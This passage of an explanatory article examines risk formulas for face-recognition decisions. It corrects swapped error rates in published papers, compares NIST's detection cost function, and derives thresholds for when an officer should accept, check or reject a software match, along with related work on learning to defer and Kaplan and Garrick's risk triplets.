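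| With 90% genuine | 10 × 0.0208 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0012 × 0.9 = 0.02188 | 10 × 0.0012 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0208 × 0.9 = 0.01992 |

The formulas are correct, but the error rates put into them are swapped. In the earlier paper, this mistake makes the calculated risk more than six times too high. In the later one, it adds only about 10 per cent, because the weights on the two error rates happen to be nearly equal. A cost of 10 multiplied by a 10 per cent share of impostors gives a weight of 1, and a cost of 1 multiplied by a 90 per cent share of genuine travellers gives a weight of 0.9. At an airport with one impostor in 10,000 travellers, the same mistake would make the calculated risk about 17 times too low.

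Even where the correction barely changes the total risk, it changes which error accounts for most of it. In the printed sum, 95 per cent of the risk appears to come from impostors who get in, but in the corrected sum, 94 per cent comes from genuine travellers whom the software fails to recognise. A manager who relied on the printed figures would choose a stricter threshold, which would stop a few more impostors and send more genuine travellers to inspection. The corrected figures support a looser threshold or a better camera.

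### Adding the risks of six attributes

The Calgary researchers also wanted a single figure for a person with several attributes, so both papers add up the risks for year of birth, gender, ethnicity, moustache, beard and glasses.

Consider a white man born in the 1930s who has no glasses, beard or moustache. With both costs at 1 and no base rates, the experiment gives these risks:

| Attribute | Risk |
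|---|---|
| Male | 0.0750 |
| Born in the 1930s | 0.0220 |
| White | 0.0967 |
| No glasses | 0.0924 |
| No beard | 0.0977 |
| No moustache | 0.0948 |
| Sum | 0.4786 |

The sum is about five times the figure for the whole database, 0.0942, even though none of his attributes is much above that figure and two are clearly below it. The six risks all describe the same event. If the network mistakes him for someone else, that one mistake raises the error rate for men, for white people, for people without glasses and so on, so the sum counts it up to six times. Adding is right for separate losses, such as those from a false match and from a flood in the server room.

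An agency needs the error rate among people who share all six of his attributes. The causal network that Lai and colleagues drew, a diagram of which factors affect which, could in principle be used to estimate it, because all six attributes lead into a single node for whether the software is correct. But there would be too little data. The categories in their results allow 784 combinations of the six attributes, so 1,199 people would average about one and a half per combination.

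### NIST's own cost function

NIST already uses a formula of this kind, though it presents it as a measure of performance and not of risk. It has run tests of software that recognises people by their voices since 1996, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. In the plan for the 2024 round, which Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, describe as the latest, NIST (2024) scores each system by a detection cost function:

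C_Det = C_Miss × P_Target × P_Miss + C_FalseAlarm × (1 − P_Target) × P_FalseAlarm

A miss is a false non-match, and a false alarm is a false match. P_Target is the assumed probability that the person sought is the one on the recording, so it corresponds to g. Apart from the symbols and the order of the two terms, this is the same as the later Calgary formula.

In its speaker recognition evaluation, NIST sets the costs of a miss and a false alarm to 1. It calculates the expected loss twice, assuming that the person sought is present in one recording in 100 and then in one in 200, and averages the results. In the previous round, *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) used one in 100 and one in 20. At one in 100, a rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate counts as much as a rise of 99 points in the miss rate, even though both errors are assigned the same cost.

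Costs and base rates enter the formula only as products, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Ferrer (2022) points out in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that all combinations with the same ratio between the products rank systems in the same way. For example, if a false alarm costs 99 times as much as a miss and the person is present half of the time, the ranking is the same as with equal costs and the person present once in 100. This is useful in a contest, but an agency has reason to record costs and base rates separately. A border force that sees only the combined weight can't tell whether to change it when the number of impostors falls.

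Ferrer recommends combining the measured error rates with the base rate that users expect in practice, so the test set doesn't need the right proportion of impostors. Costs are harder to set, and Ferrer advises choosing them with experts in the task. *t-DCF* (2018), which covers systems that must also detect faked voices, gives the example of a bank, which may lose far more by admitting an intruder than by turning away a customer. It has the evaluator fix the costs before seeing any scores, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular system. In practice, people often borrow costs from others. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 contest, uses costs of 1 and a base rate of one in 100, like NIST's.

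Unlike the Calgary papers, NIST then divides the result by the expected loss of the best policy that ignores the recording, which is either always accepting or always rejecting. According to Ferrer, a system that scores above 1 is worse than having no system.

At the Calgary checkpoint, where one traveller in ten is an impostor, letting everyone through would give an expected loss of 1 per traveller, and inspecting everyone would give 0.9. Using the software gives an expected loss of 0.01992, about 2 per cent of the loss from inspecting everyone.

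With one impostor in 10,000, admitting everyone without inspection has an expected loss of 0.001. Following the software has an expected loss of 0.0208, about 21 times as much, nearly all of it from needless inspections. The loss of 10 assigned to admitting an impostor is probably too low for such an airport, though taken at face value it implies that the agency should stop using the software. The software reduces the expected loss there only if admitting an impostor is at least 208 times as bad as a needless inspection, a ratio many people would readily accept. The comparison also assumes that the number of impostors stays fixed, but an airport that stopped checking faces would soon attract more of them.

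### Risk as statisticians use the word

In statistical decision theory, "risk" means expected loss. The usage goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who worked out the theory between 1939 and 1950. NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, published the term in this sense long before it advised agencies to estimate annual losses. *Uniformly Best Constant Risk and Minimax Point Estimates* (Peterson, 1952), which appeared in the bureau's journal, refers to "the risk or expected loss" of estimating an unknown quantity in a particular way and credits the concept to Wald.

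Peterson distinguishes the risk function from the expected risk. The risk function gives the expected loss for each possible state of the world. At the checkpoint, if the traveller is an impostor, the expected loss from accepting the software's answer is 10 × 0.0012 = 0.012. If the traveller is genuine, it is 1 × 0.0208 = 0.0208. The expected risk is the average of these values, weighted by the prior probability of each state. With one impostor in ten travellers, it is 0.1 × 0.012 + 0.9 × 0.0208 = 0.01992.

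The later Calgary formula gives an expected risk in the statistical sense. The earlier one adds the two values of the risk function, 0.012 and 0.0208, to get 0.0328, without weighting them by how often each state occurs. This sum can still be useful to someone who is comparing two systems and doesn't know the base rate, but it is not the average loss at any particular checkpoint.

The average loss matters partly because a border agency makes the same choice many times. At 0.01992 per traveller, the losses over a million travellers equal about 20,000 needless inspections, and chance will change that total fairly little. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) sets out the standard result that taking the decision with the lowest expected loss in each case also gives the lowest expected loss over all cases. An officer therefore doesn't have to choose between doing the best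 for the traveller in front of her and for the year's total, provided that the losses include whatever matters to that traveller.

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to rely on mean loss alone. They suggest also looking at quantiles, such as the loss that a system exceeds in only one trial out of 20. Two checkpoints can have the same mean loss even if one has steady small losses and the other has rare but very large ones. Some outcomes may also be too rare or too grave for any average to describe.

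### What the officer sees

Wald's risk function and the error rates both take the true state of affairs as given. The false match rate, for example, applies to travellers known to be impostors. But an officer at a desk knows what the software recommended and wants to know whether it is correct.

In an example with 100,000 travellers at the Calgary checkpoint, 90,000 are genuine and 10,000 are impostors. The example uses the error rates for people born in the 1930s.

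| Recommendation | Genuine | Impostors | Total | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 88,128 | 12 | 88,140 | 0.014% |
| "No match" | 1,872 | 9,988 | 11,860 | 15.8% |

The officer cannot tell from either error rate alone how likely a result is to be wrong. The software wrongly passes 0.12 per cent of impostors, but only 0.014 per cent of its "match" results are wrong, because most travellers are genuine. It fails to recognise about 2 per cent of genuine travellers, but nearly 16 per cent of its "no match" results are wrong.

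The risk of accepting a recommendation is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. For a "match", this is 0.00014 × 10, or about 0.0014. For a "no match", it is 0.158 × 1 = 0.158, more than a hundred times as high, even though the error is less serious. The overall figure of 0.01992 is the average of these two risks, weighted by how often each recommendation appears. The average is useful to a manager deciding whether to buy the software, but an operator deciding whether to accept a recommendation without checking it needs the separate figures, since no single recommendation carries the average risk. Lai and colleagues' definition refers to accepting the system's decision, so it fits the separate figures better than the average that their formula produces.

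The chance that a result is wrong depends heavily on the base rate. With one impostor in 10,000 travellers, about one "match" in eight million is wrong, while 99.5 per cent of "no match" results are wrong. Impostors are so rare that almost everyone the software fails to match is a genuine traveller, even though the software is no worse than before.

Police in London provide real figures of both kinds. Their live face-recognition cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police put false alerts at 0.0003 per cent of more than three million faces scanned. The local news site South West Londoner gives a rate of 0.56 per cent for 2025, down from 87.5 per cent in 2020. The rates differ because the police figure is a share of all faces scanned, while the news site's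 is a share of alerts.

The British Transport Police then tried facial recognition cameras at railway stations. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), they scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate per face was about 0.0003 per cent, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the only alert was wrong. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, and one alert is too little data to estimate a rate. Still, an officer who trusted the alert because of the tiny error rate would have stopped an innocent person.

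An assessor who counts only arrests can assign such a mistake an impact of zero even when it harms someone. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year, none of which led to an arrest, and adds that trained officers review every alert before acting. But South West Londoner describes a man whom officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

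Even the separate figures for "match" and "no match" are averages over many travellers, some of whom the software recognised easily and some of whom it nearly rejected. Most such software produces a score before it displays a result, and that score could in principle give each traveller a separate probability. In the FERET experiment, however, the score would have misled an officer. Among 11 people whom Lai and colleagues picked at random, the network correctly identified a man with a score of 7.7 but misidentified a woman with a score of 9.5.

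*The BOSARIS Toolkit* warns that raw scores usually lead to poor decisions unless they are calibrated, that is, converted to probabilities so that about 90 per cent of the cases given a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be true. But Ferrer and Ramos note that a perfectly calibrated system can still be useless if it gives every case the base rate. At the Calgary checkpoint, such a system would display "90 per cent genuine" for every traveller, including impostors.

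## When to accept, check or reject

An officer who sees "match" on her screen can accept the result and let the traveller through, reject it and send him to the slow manual inspection, or check it first, for example by comparing his face with the photograph herself and asking him a few questions. She should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

The choice depends on her trust, meaning her own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is correct. Lai and colleagues take a rule for acting on it from work by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998). The operator should accept without checking if

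Trust > 1 − C_v / C_a

where C_v is the cost of checking and C_a is the cost of wrongly accepting. Lai and colleagues don't derive the rule, but it follows from comparing two expected losses:

1. An officer who accepts loses nothing if the recommendation is right and C_a if it is wrong. If her trust is t, she puts the probability of an error at 1 − t, so her expected loss is (1 − t) × C_a.
2. An officer who checks pays C_v every time. If the check always reveals the truth, she then makes the right decision and loses nothing more.
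3. Accepting is therefore better when (1 − t) × C_a is less than C_v. Dividing both sides by C_a and rearranging gives t > 1 − C_v / C_a.

At the Calgary checkpoint, wrongly accepting a "match" admits an impostor, which counts as a loss of 10. Suppose a check counts as a loss of 0.5, half that of a needless inspection. To skip the check, the officer would then need a trust of at least 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. If admitting an impostor counted as a loss of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.995.

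### Three zones

This rule leaves out rejection. An officer whose trust is 0.3 would check under it, even though she thinks the traveller is probably an impostor. Rejecting a correct "match" causes a loss of 1, the harm of a needless inspection, so the expected loss from rejecting equals her trust, t. That is less than the loss of 0.5 from checking whenever t is below 0.5.

| Trust | Accept | Check | Reject | Lowest loss |
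|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Reject |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | Check |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | Check |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.97 | Accept |

With a perfect check, the officer should reject below 0.5, check between 0.5 and 0.95, and accept above 0.95. The zones are lopsided because admitting an impostor is ten times as bad as inspecting a genuine traveller.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) proves the same rule for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore, verify or trust a paper. The proof also gives a limit on the cost of checking, above which checking is never worthwhile. Without a check, the officer would accept at a probability above 10/11. At that threshold, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of about 0.909, which is the most a perfect check could save her, so she should never check if checking costs more than that. In general,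 the limit is C_a × C_r / (C_a + C_r), where C_r is the cost of wrongly rejecting.

The zones are different for a "no match" because the harms are reversed. Wrongly accepting a "no match" does 1 unit of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 10, so the officer should accept it when the probability that it is right is above 0.5 and reject it only when that probability is below 0.05. At the Calgary checkpoint, about 84 per cent of "no match" results are right, so the officer should accept them without checking. At an airport with one impostor in 10,000 travellers, only about 0.5 per cent are right, so the officer should reject the result and let the traveller through. Few border agencies would adopt that policy. If the agency thinks that admitting an impostor is more than about 105 times as bad as a needless inspection, the officer should check instead.

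### Checks that miss errors

Suppose the officer catches only half of the wrong matches she checks, though she never doubts a correct one. A check now costs 0.5 plus the expected loss from the errors it misses, which is half of (1 − t) × 10. Accepting beats checking when

(1 − t) × 10 < 0.5 + (1 − t) × 5

which simplifies to t > 0.90. The threshold for accepting over checking has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. If a check catches a share e of the errors, the threshold is 1 − C_v / (e × C_a).

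An officer with a trust of 0.92 has an expected loss of 0.8 if she accepts, however good her checks are. If her checks are perfect, checking has an expected loss of 0.5, so she should check. If they catch only half of impostors, the expected loss is 0.5 for the check plus 0.4 for the impostors it misses, or 0.9, so she should accept. Accepting is then the better choice only because checking is worse, and her expected loss has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. A manager who sees officers accept more results without checking may therefore conclude that the software has improved, when in fact the officers are badly trained at comparing faces.

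Accepting beats the half-effective check when her trust is above 0.90, but she can also reject, which beats the check below about 0.917. Checking is therefore never the best option, and she should reject below 0.909 and accept above it. At 0.905, for example, the expected loss is 0.905 for rejecting, 0.95 for accepting and 0.975 for checking. With these losses, a check has to catch more than 55 per cent of errors to be the best option at any level of trust. If it catches 80 per cent, checking is best between about 0.83 and 0.94.

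A rule doctors use to decide whether a test is worth doing helps to explain why the zone disappears. A test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In an example from the National Academies Press, a patient's probability of disease would be 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one. Many physicians would think this difference too small to make the test worthwhile for diagnosis. Similarly, if an officer with a trust of 0.80 makes a half-effective check and finds nothing wrong, her trust rises only to 0.89. That is still below 0.909, so she should reject the "match" whatever she finds, and the check would be useless even if it were free. If her trust starts above about 0.83, the check can change her decision, but it saves at most 0.45 on average and costs 0.5.

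These figures assume that a check gives a plain yes or no. An officer usually sees degrees of resemblance, and she could demand a closer match from a traveller she already doubts. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who treat a graded test as a yes-or-no one calculate a testing zone that is too narrow. A check that looks worthless in the simple calculation may therefore be worth making. However, officers also sometimes doubt genuine travellers. If the half-effective check wrongly rejected one correct "match" in ten, it would add about 0.09 to the expected loss at a trust of 0.92.

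### The same rule in medicine, machine recognition and banking

The three zones are much older than the Calgary papers. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without further tests above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. The thresholds depend on how reliable and how dangerous the test is, and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

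In medical diagnosis, a miss is often worse than a false alarm, the reverse of the case for a "match". Suppose missing a disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy person, and doing a perfect test is half as bad as treating a healthy person. The doctor should then test when the probability of disease is between 5 and 50 per cent, and treat without testing when it is higher.

Doctors still use these thresholds. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* defines the testing threshold as the lowest probability of disease at which a positive result would raise that probability above the treatment threshold. This definition accounts for the test's accuracy but not its cost. By this definition, the testing threshold for the half-effective check would be 0.83, although at a cost of 0.5 the check isn't worth making at any level of trust.

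The standard reference in machine recognition is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), where "reject" has a different meaning. Chow's machine rejects a case when it does not assign it to any class. According to the lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, "another system or … a human supervisor" may then investigate, so Chow's reject option corresponds to the officer's check. Under Chow's rule, the machine should classify a case only if the probability of the most likely class is at least 1 minus the ratio of the loss from rejecting to the loss from an error. This is the same as the Calgary threshold. The rule treats all errors as equally bad. With two classes, a loss of 1 for an error and a loss of 0.1 for rejecting, the machine rejects a case whenever both classes have a probability below 0.9.

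Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the machine declines to decide. Suppose an agency lets its software decide cases in which the estimated probability that its answer is right is at least 95 per cent. If the agency lowers the limit to 94 per cent and the software decides 1,000 more cases, between 50 and 60 of those should be wrong. The agency can estimate this without learning the true answer in any of the cases, provided that the software's probabilities are right.

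Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers how to choose between two actions when errors have different costs and nobody can check. It can be right to act as if the less probable state were true. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card purchase and earns 2 per cent if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. The bank should therefore approve a $50 purchase if it is more than 77 per cent likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 purchase only if it is more than 96 per cent likely. At 95 per cent, it should refuse the $1,000 purchase even though the purchase is probably legitimate.

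Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. In a set of German credit data, refusing a loan to a good customer costs 1, the lost profit, and refusing a bad customer costs 0, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Suppose the bank has four customers, one good and one bad who get loans, and one good and one bad who are refused. It loses 4. If all four had received loans and repaid them, it would have gained 4. The difference is 8, but the published costs put it at 6. This mistake distorts any total the bank reports as its risk, but doesn't change which loans it should approve.

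### Passing cases between models and people

Machine learning researchers now study this choice as learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert, who may be a person or another model. Much of the basic logic is unchanged. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) develops a new method for training such a rule and proves that, with suitable settings, the resulting rule is equivalent to Chow's. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that when experts charge a fee, consulting one is better than using the model's own prediction if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. The half-effective check fails this condition at a trust of 0.92, because it reduces the expected loss by 0.4, which is less than its fee of 0.5.

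*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adds that the expert can also be wrong. The system incurs a loss if it relies on the model and the model is wrong, or if it defers to the expert and the expert is wrong. Because the expert's reliability changes over time, the rule for deferring has to change too. Suppose an officer catches 80 per cent of wrong matches in the morning and 50 per cent at the end of a night shift. At a trust of 0.92, she should check in the morning and accept at the end of the night shift, even though the software and the kind of traveller are the same.

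In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) objected to designs that encourage people to trust a model whenever its confidence passes a fixed level. If the model is probably wrong but the person is even more likely to be wrong, telling the person to rely on their own judgment makes an error more likely. They instead compared the model's and the person's chances of being right in each case.

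An agency can also improve its experts' decisions by giving them more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and a source of information to buy for that expert, such as a second photograph from a visa file. An officer who is poor at judging faces unaided may be the best choice once she has the photograph, if it reduces her errors by enough to outweigh both its cost and her colleagues' advantage.

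All of this assumes that somebody knows how good the experts are, and finding out costs money. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) criticises earlier methods for generally taking this knowledge as given, and accounts for the cost of querying experts during training. A border agency would have the same expense, because it can only learn what share of impostors its officers catch by sending some known impostors, or actors, to the desk.

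### When checking gets dearer or the adviser has interests

The cost of a check also varies. If 300 people are waiting, each minute an officer spends on one traveller delays all the others. If the queue raises the cost of a perfect check from 0.5 to 0.8, the checking zone shrinks from 0.5–0.95 to 0.8–0.92. Kuhle applies this to science, where AI makes papers easier to write and more of them compete for the same attention. The cost of checking any one paper rises because readers could have spent the time on another. In the limit, readers check almost no papers, ignoring authors below a certain reputation and believing those above it. If AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, the zone widens again.

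This is a mathematical model, and it doesn't measure how readers behave. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which 23 per cent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, and 65 per cent when it listed only a junior one. That fits a rule based on reputation, but it doesn't show that a shortage of attention was the cause.

*PA-User* (2026) simulates people with similar limits who decide whether to accept, verify or discard material that may be AI-generated. Each has a limited amount of effort to use, and the stakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions. If the stakes are set to zero for every subject, the simulated user always accepts the material.

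So far, we have assumed that a recommendation is equally likely to be right whether or not anyone checks it. That may be true of a face-matching program, but a shopping site that earns a higher commission on one product has a reason to recommend it too often. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) models a consumer who can accept, reject or verify such a recommendation. Like the officer, she should verify if it costs less than the loss she expects from accepting without checking. But the site takes her threshold into account when it decides how many bad products to recommend.

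Gao and Ma prove that easier checking never increases a site's false recommendations if the site decides case by case, after seeing the quality of each product. But if the site can commit to a policy in advance, easier checking can make its recommendations worse and leave consumers worse off. A site that wants borderline consumers to accept without checking has to keep its standards fairly high. Once checking is easy enough that those consumers will check anyway, the site gains less from persuading them and may recommend more bad products to the people who still don't check. This can happen when a few consumers find checking far harder than the rest do, or when the public includes both sophisticated and naive people. If checking becomes easier or harder, an assessor can't assume that an earlier estimate of how often recommendations are wrong still holds.

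### Trust and trustworthiness

The officer acts on her trust in the recommendation, but her losses depend on its trustworthiness, which is the actual probability that it is correct. Suppose she believes that a "match" has a 0.97 probability of being right when the true probability is 0.90. She accepts it, thinking her expected loss is 0.3, when it is actually 1.0. Her expected loss would have been 0.9 if she had rejected it and 0.5 if she had used a perfect check.

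Too little trust adds less loss than too much in this example. An officer who believes the probability is 0.90 when it is really 0.97 checks, for a loss of 0.5, when accepting would have meant an expected loss of 0.3. Her mistake adds 0.2 per traveller, compared with 0.5 for too much trust. A mistaken belief adds no loss if it doesn't change her decision. For example, if she believes the probability is 0.60 and it is really 0.90, she still checks, as she should.

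Stølen (2019), in *Uncertainty, Subjectivity, Trust and Risk*, calls trust well-founded when it equals trustworthiness. For this decision, the officer only needs both numbers to fall in the same zone. Near a threshold, however, even a small difference can put them in different zones, and an officer who doesn't know the true number can't know how close it is to a threshold.

An officer's estimate of how far to trust a "match" may be wrong because somebody gave her the wrong figure. Lai and colleagues mention a method that calculates trustworthiness from a system's error rates, so that a more accurate system counts as more reliable. The method leaves out the base rate. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when only the base rate has changed. If a "match" is 97 per cent likely to be right at a crossing where one traveller in ten is an impostor, a "match" based on the same evidence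 is only 78 per cent likely to be right at a desk where half of the travellers are impostors. An officer who moves to that desk and still assumes 97 per cent will accept results that she ought to check.

Software's estimated probabilities can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best balance between errors and refusals, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds did better in its tests on satellite-style images that combined several sensors. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still tends to rank cases in the right order. In such cases, Elkan recommends finding by experiment the score at which to switch actions. An agency could do this for its officers' software if it had enough cases with known outcomes.

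### High trust with high stakes

It is tempting to treat trust as the opposite of risk, so that high trust means low risk. Solhaug, Elgesem and Stølen argued against this in a 2007 paper, and Stølen sets out the argument again in the 2019 slides. Trust covers only the probability that the other party will do what is expected. Risk also depends on what the trusting party stands to lose. If p is trust and c is the harm, the risk is

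r(1 − p, c)

where r, like NIST's function, may be a product or some other rule. With a product, an operator who has a trust of 0.99 and 1,000 at stake bears a risk of 10. One with a trust of 0.60 and 1 at stake bears a risk of 0.4. The person with more trust has 25 times the risk.

High trust may even go with high risk, because people put more at stake with those they trust. A traveller might lend his pen to a stranger but his car to his brother. Some writers therefore take the contrary view that trust is a willingness to accept risk and so rises with it. Stølen answers that they confuse trust with the value at stake. High trust may justify a larger stake but doesn't make the stake larger. For example, someone can trust a colleague completely with a trivial errand.

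Lai and colleagues also deny that trust is proportional to the inverse of risk, but for the weaker reason that some risk may remain even when trust is high. A defender of the simple view could reply that the remaining risk is small. The argument from stakes is harder to answer because the remaining risk can be arbitrarily large if enough is at stake. The simple view is right in one limited case, when the stake is fixed. The expected loss from accepting then falls by the same amount for each percentage point that well-founded trust rises.

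If a perfect check costs 0.5 and checking is better than rejecting, then under the acceptance rule an operator should accept without checking when the stake is at most 0.5 / (1 − t).

| Trust | Largest cost of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 500 |

An officer whose trust in the software is 0.99 should therefore admit, without checking, a man who may have borrowed his cousin's passport to take a job, if wrongly admitting him would cause a loss of 10. With the same trust, she should check a traveller who resembles a murderer the police are looking for, if admitting an impostor could cause a loss of 1,000.

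## Definitions that need more than two numbers

A 10 per cent chance of losing 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 have the same expected loss of 1, so an officer who follows the acceptance rule should pay the same to avoid either. Several prominent risk scholars think it is a mistake to treat these risks as equally bad, and that one likelihood and one impact are not enough to describe a risk. Some of them want a list of everything that could go wrong, with a probability and a consequence for each. Others put uncertainty ahead of probability and want to know how much evidence supports each figure.

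### What can happen, how likely it is and what would follow

The list comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which first distinguishes risk from uncertainty and from hazard. Risk requires a possible loss as well as uncertainty, so an heir who will receive either $1 million or $2 million after tax faces uncertainty but no risk. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one.

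Kaplan and Garrick also conclude that risk is relative to the observer, because it depends on what the observer knows. In their example, someone in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a checkpoint officer who knows that a forger is selling passports from a stolen batch should see a greater risk than a colleague who doesn't, even though both face the same travellers.

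A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events is a scenario, s, with a probability, p, and a consequence, x. The three together make a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

With invented figures, and losses again measured in needless inspections, the set for a checkpoint might look like this.

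| Scenario | Probability per traveller | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine traveller inspected needlessly | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02010101 |
| Impostor enters to take a job | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00010101 |
| Wanted murderer enters | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.00000101 |
| Bomber enters | 0.00000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 |

The scenarios must not overlap, or the same event would count more than once. The Calgary researchers broke this rule when they added up the risks of a traveller's six attributes.

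To get the last column, the analyst sorts the scenarios from smallest to largest loss and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting that column against the losses gives a staircase. Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through it, called the risk curve, because each scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The best-known risk curves came from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power stations. They showed how often air crashes, dam failures and other accidents killed at least a given number of people.

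The approach is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that people sometimes use "risk" to mean only the probability that a system will fail within a given time, but that a quantitative analysis computes the probabilities and consequences of the failure scenarios. The analyst can then describe the risk with the probability distribution of the outcomes, which contains the same information as a risk curve.

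### Probability "and" consequence

Kaplan and Garrick call the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading, and would change "times" to "and". For a single scenario, multiplying can give a rare disaster the same risk as a frequent nuisance. For several scenarios, multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding the results gives the expected loss. This is only the mean of the risk curve, and they hold that the risk is the whole curve.

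The expected loss at the checkpoint is 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.032 per traveller. Suppose a stricter system stops every bomber but sends 3 per cent of travellers to needless inspections, with the other scenarios unchanged. Its expected loss is the same, 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.032. A manager who sees only that figure has no reason to prefer either system, although only the first lets in bombers, at a rate of one per 100 million travellers.

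The two risk curves cross because the stricter system has a higher probability of a small loss and a lower probability of an enormous one. Kaplan and Garrick write that when curves cross, the risks differ but nobody can readily call one bigger. They would rather show decision-makers the curves and the cost of each design, and ask whether the difference is worth the money.

Some losses are also hard to measure on a common scale. An official may be unwilling to say how many needless inspections are as bad as a bombing. Kaplan and Garrick let her measure different kinds of damage separately, in which case the curve becomes a surface. Their example is a train that carries spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. They tabulate the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. The probability that at least one person receives the smallest dose in the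 table is about 12 in a million, and for a dose a million times larger it is about 1.7 in a million.

A critic of the Reactor Safety Study could object that no list of scenarios is complete, and that the worrying ones are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree, but note that the same is true of whatever would be built instead of a reactor. They add an "other" category to the list and estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Here the evidence is that no unlisted scenario has happened yet. If an agency initially considers every frequency equally plausible and then admits a million travellers without an unlisted scenario occurring, the theorem gives a probability of about one in a million for the next traveller.

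This is a sensible estimate of how often surprises happen, but it doesn't measure how harmful they would be. If the unlisted event were as harmful as a bombing, it would add 1 to the checkpoint's expected loss of 0.032, and the analyst's work would have covered only about 3 per cent of the risk. The estimate also assumes that the next million travellers will be like the last million, although forgers have good reason to change their methods.

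When Kaplan and Garrick presented a risk curve, someone would invariably ask how confident they were in it. To answer, they distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is how often a scenario would occur if the same thing were done many times, and a probability is a degree of confidence. An analyst can therefore give probabilities for different frequencies. She might be 50 per cent confident that bombers get in no more than once per 100 million travellers, and 90 per cent confident that they get in no more than once per 10 million. Each level of confidence gives its own curve, so the fuller definition of risk is a family of curves. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommended this form as the most general and useful way to state a likelihood, and insisted that the set of triplets be complete, or at least contain all the important scenarios.

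Engineers have adopted the list of triplets more readily than the objection to multiplying probability by consequence. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) describes the triplets as the root of engineering risk, but computes the risk of each scenario as its consequence times its probability. This keeps part of the original idea, because the list still shows where the total comes from. At the first checkpoint, for example, needless inspections account for 0.02 of the total of 0.032, and bombers for 0.01.

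*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) objects instead that the definition is too vague to use until the analyst decides what likelihood and consequence mean. Most researchers assume, without saying so, that likelihood is a probability and consequence is a single number. The paper also claims that the scale of consequences doesn't affect decisions as long as worse scenarios receive worse values. That is true of equally likely scenarios, but not of expected losses. If the loss from an impostor who takes a job rose from 10 to 500, the four scenarios would stay in the same order of severity, but the impostor's contribution to the expected loss would rise from 0.001 to 0.05 and exceed that of the needless inspections.

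### Averaging the worst cases

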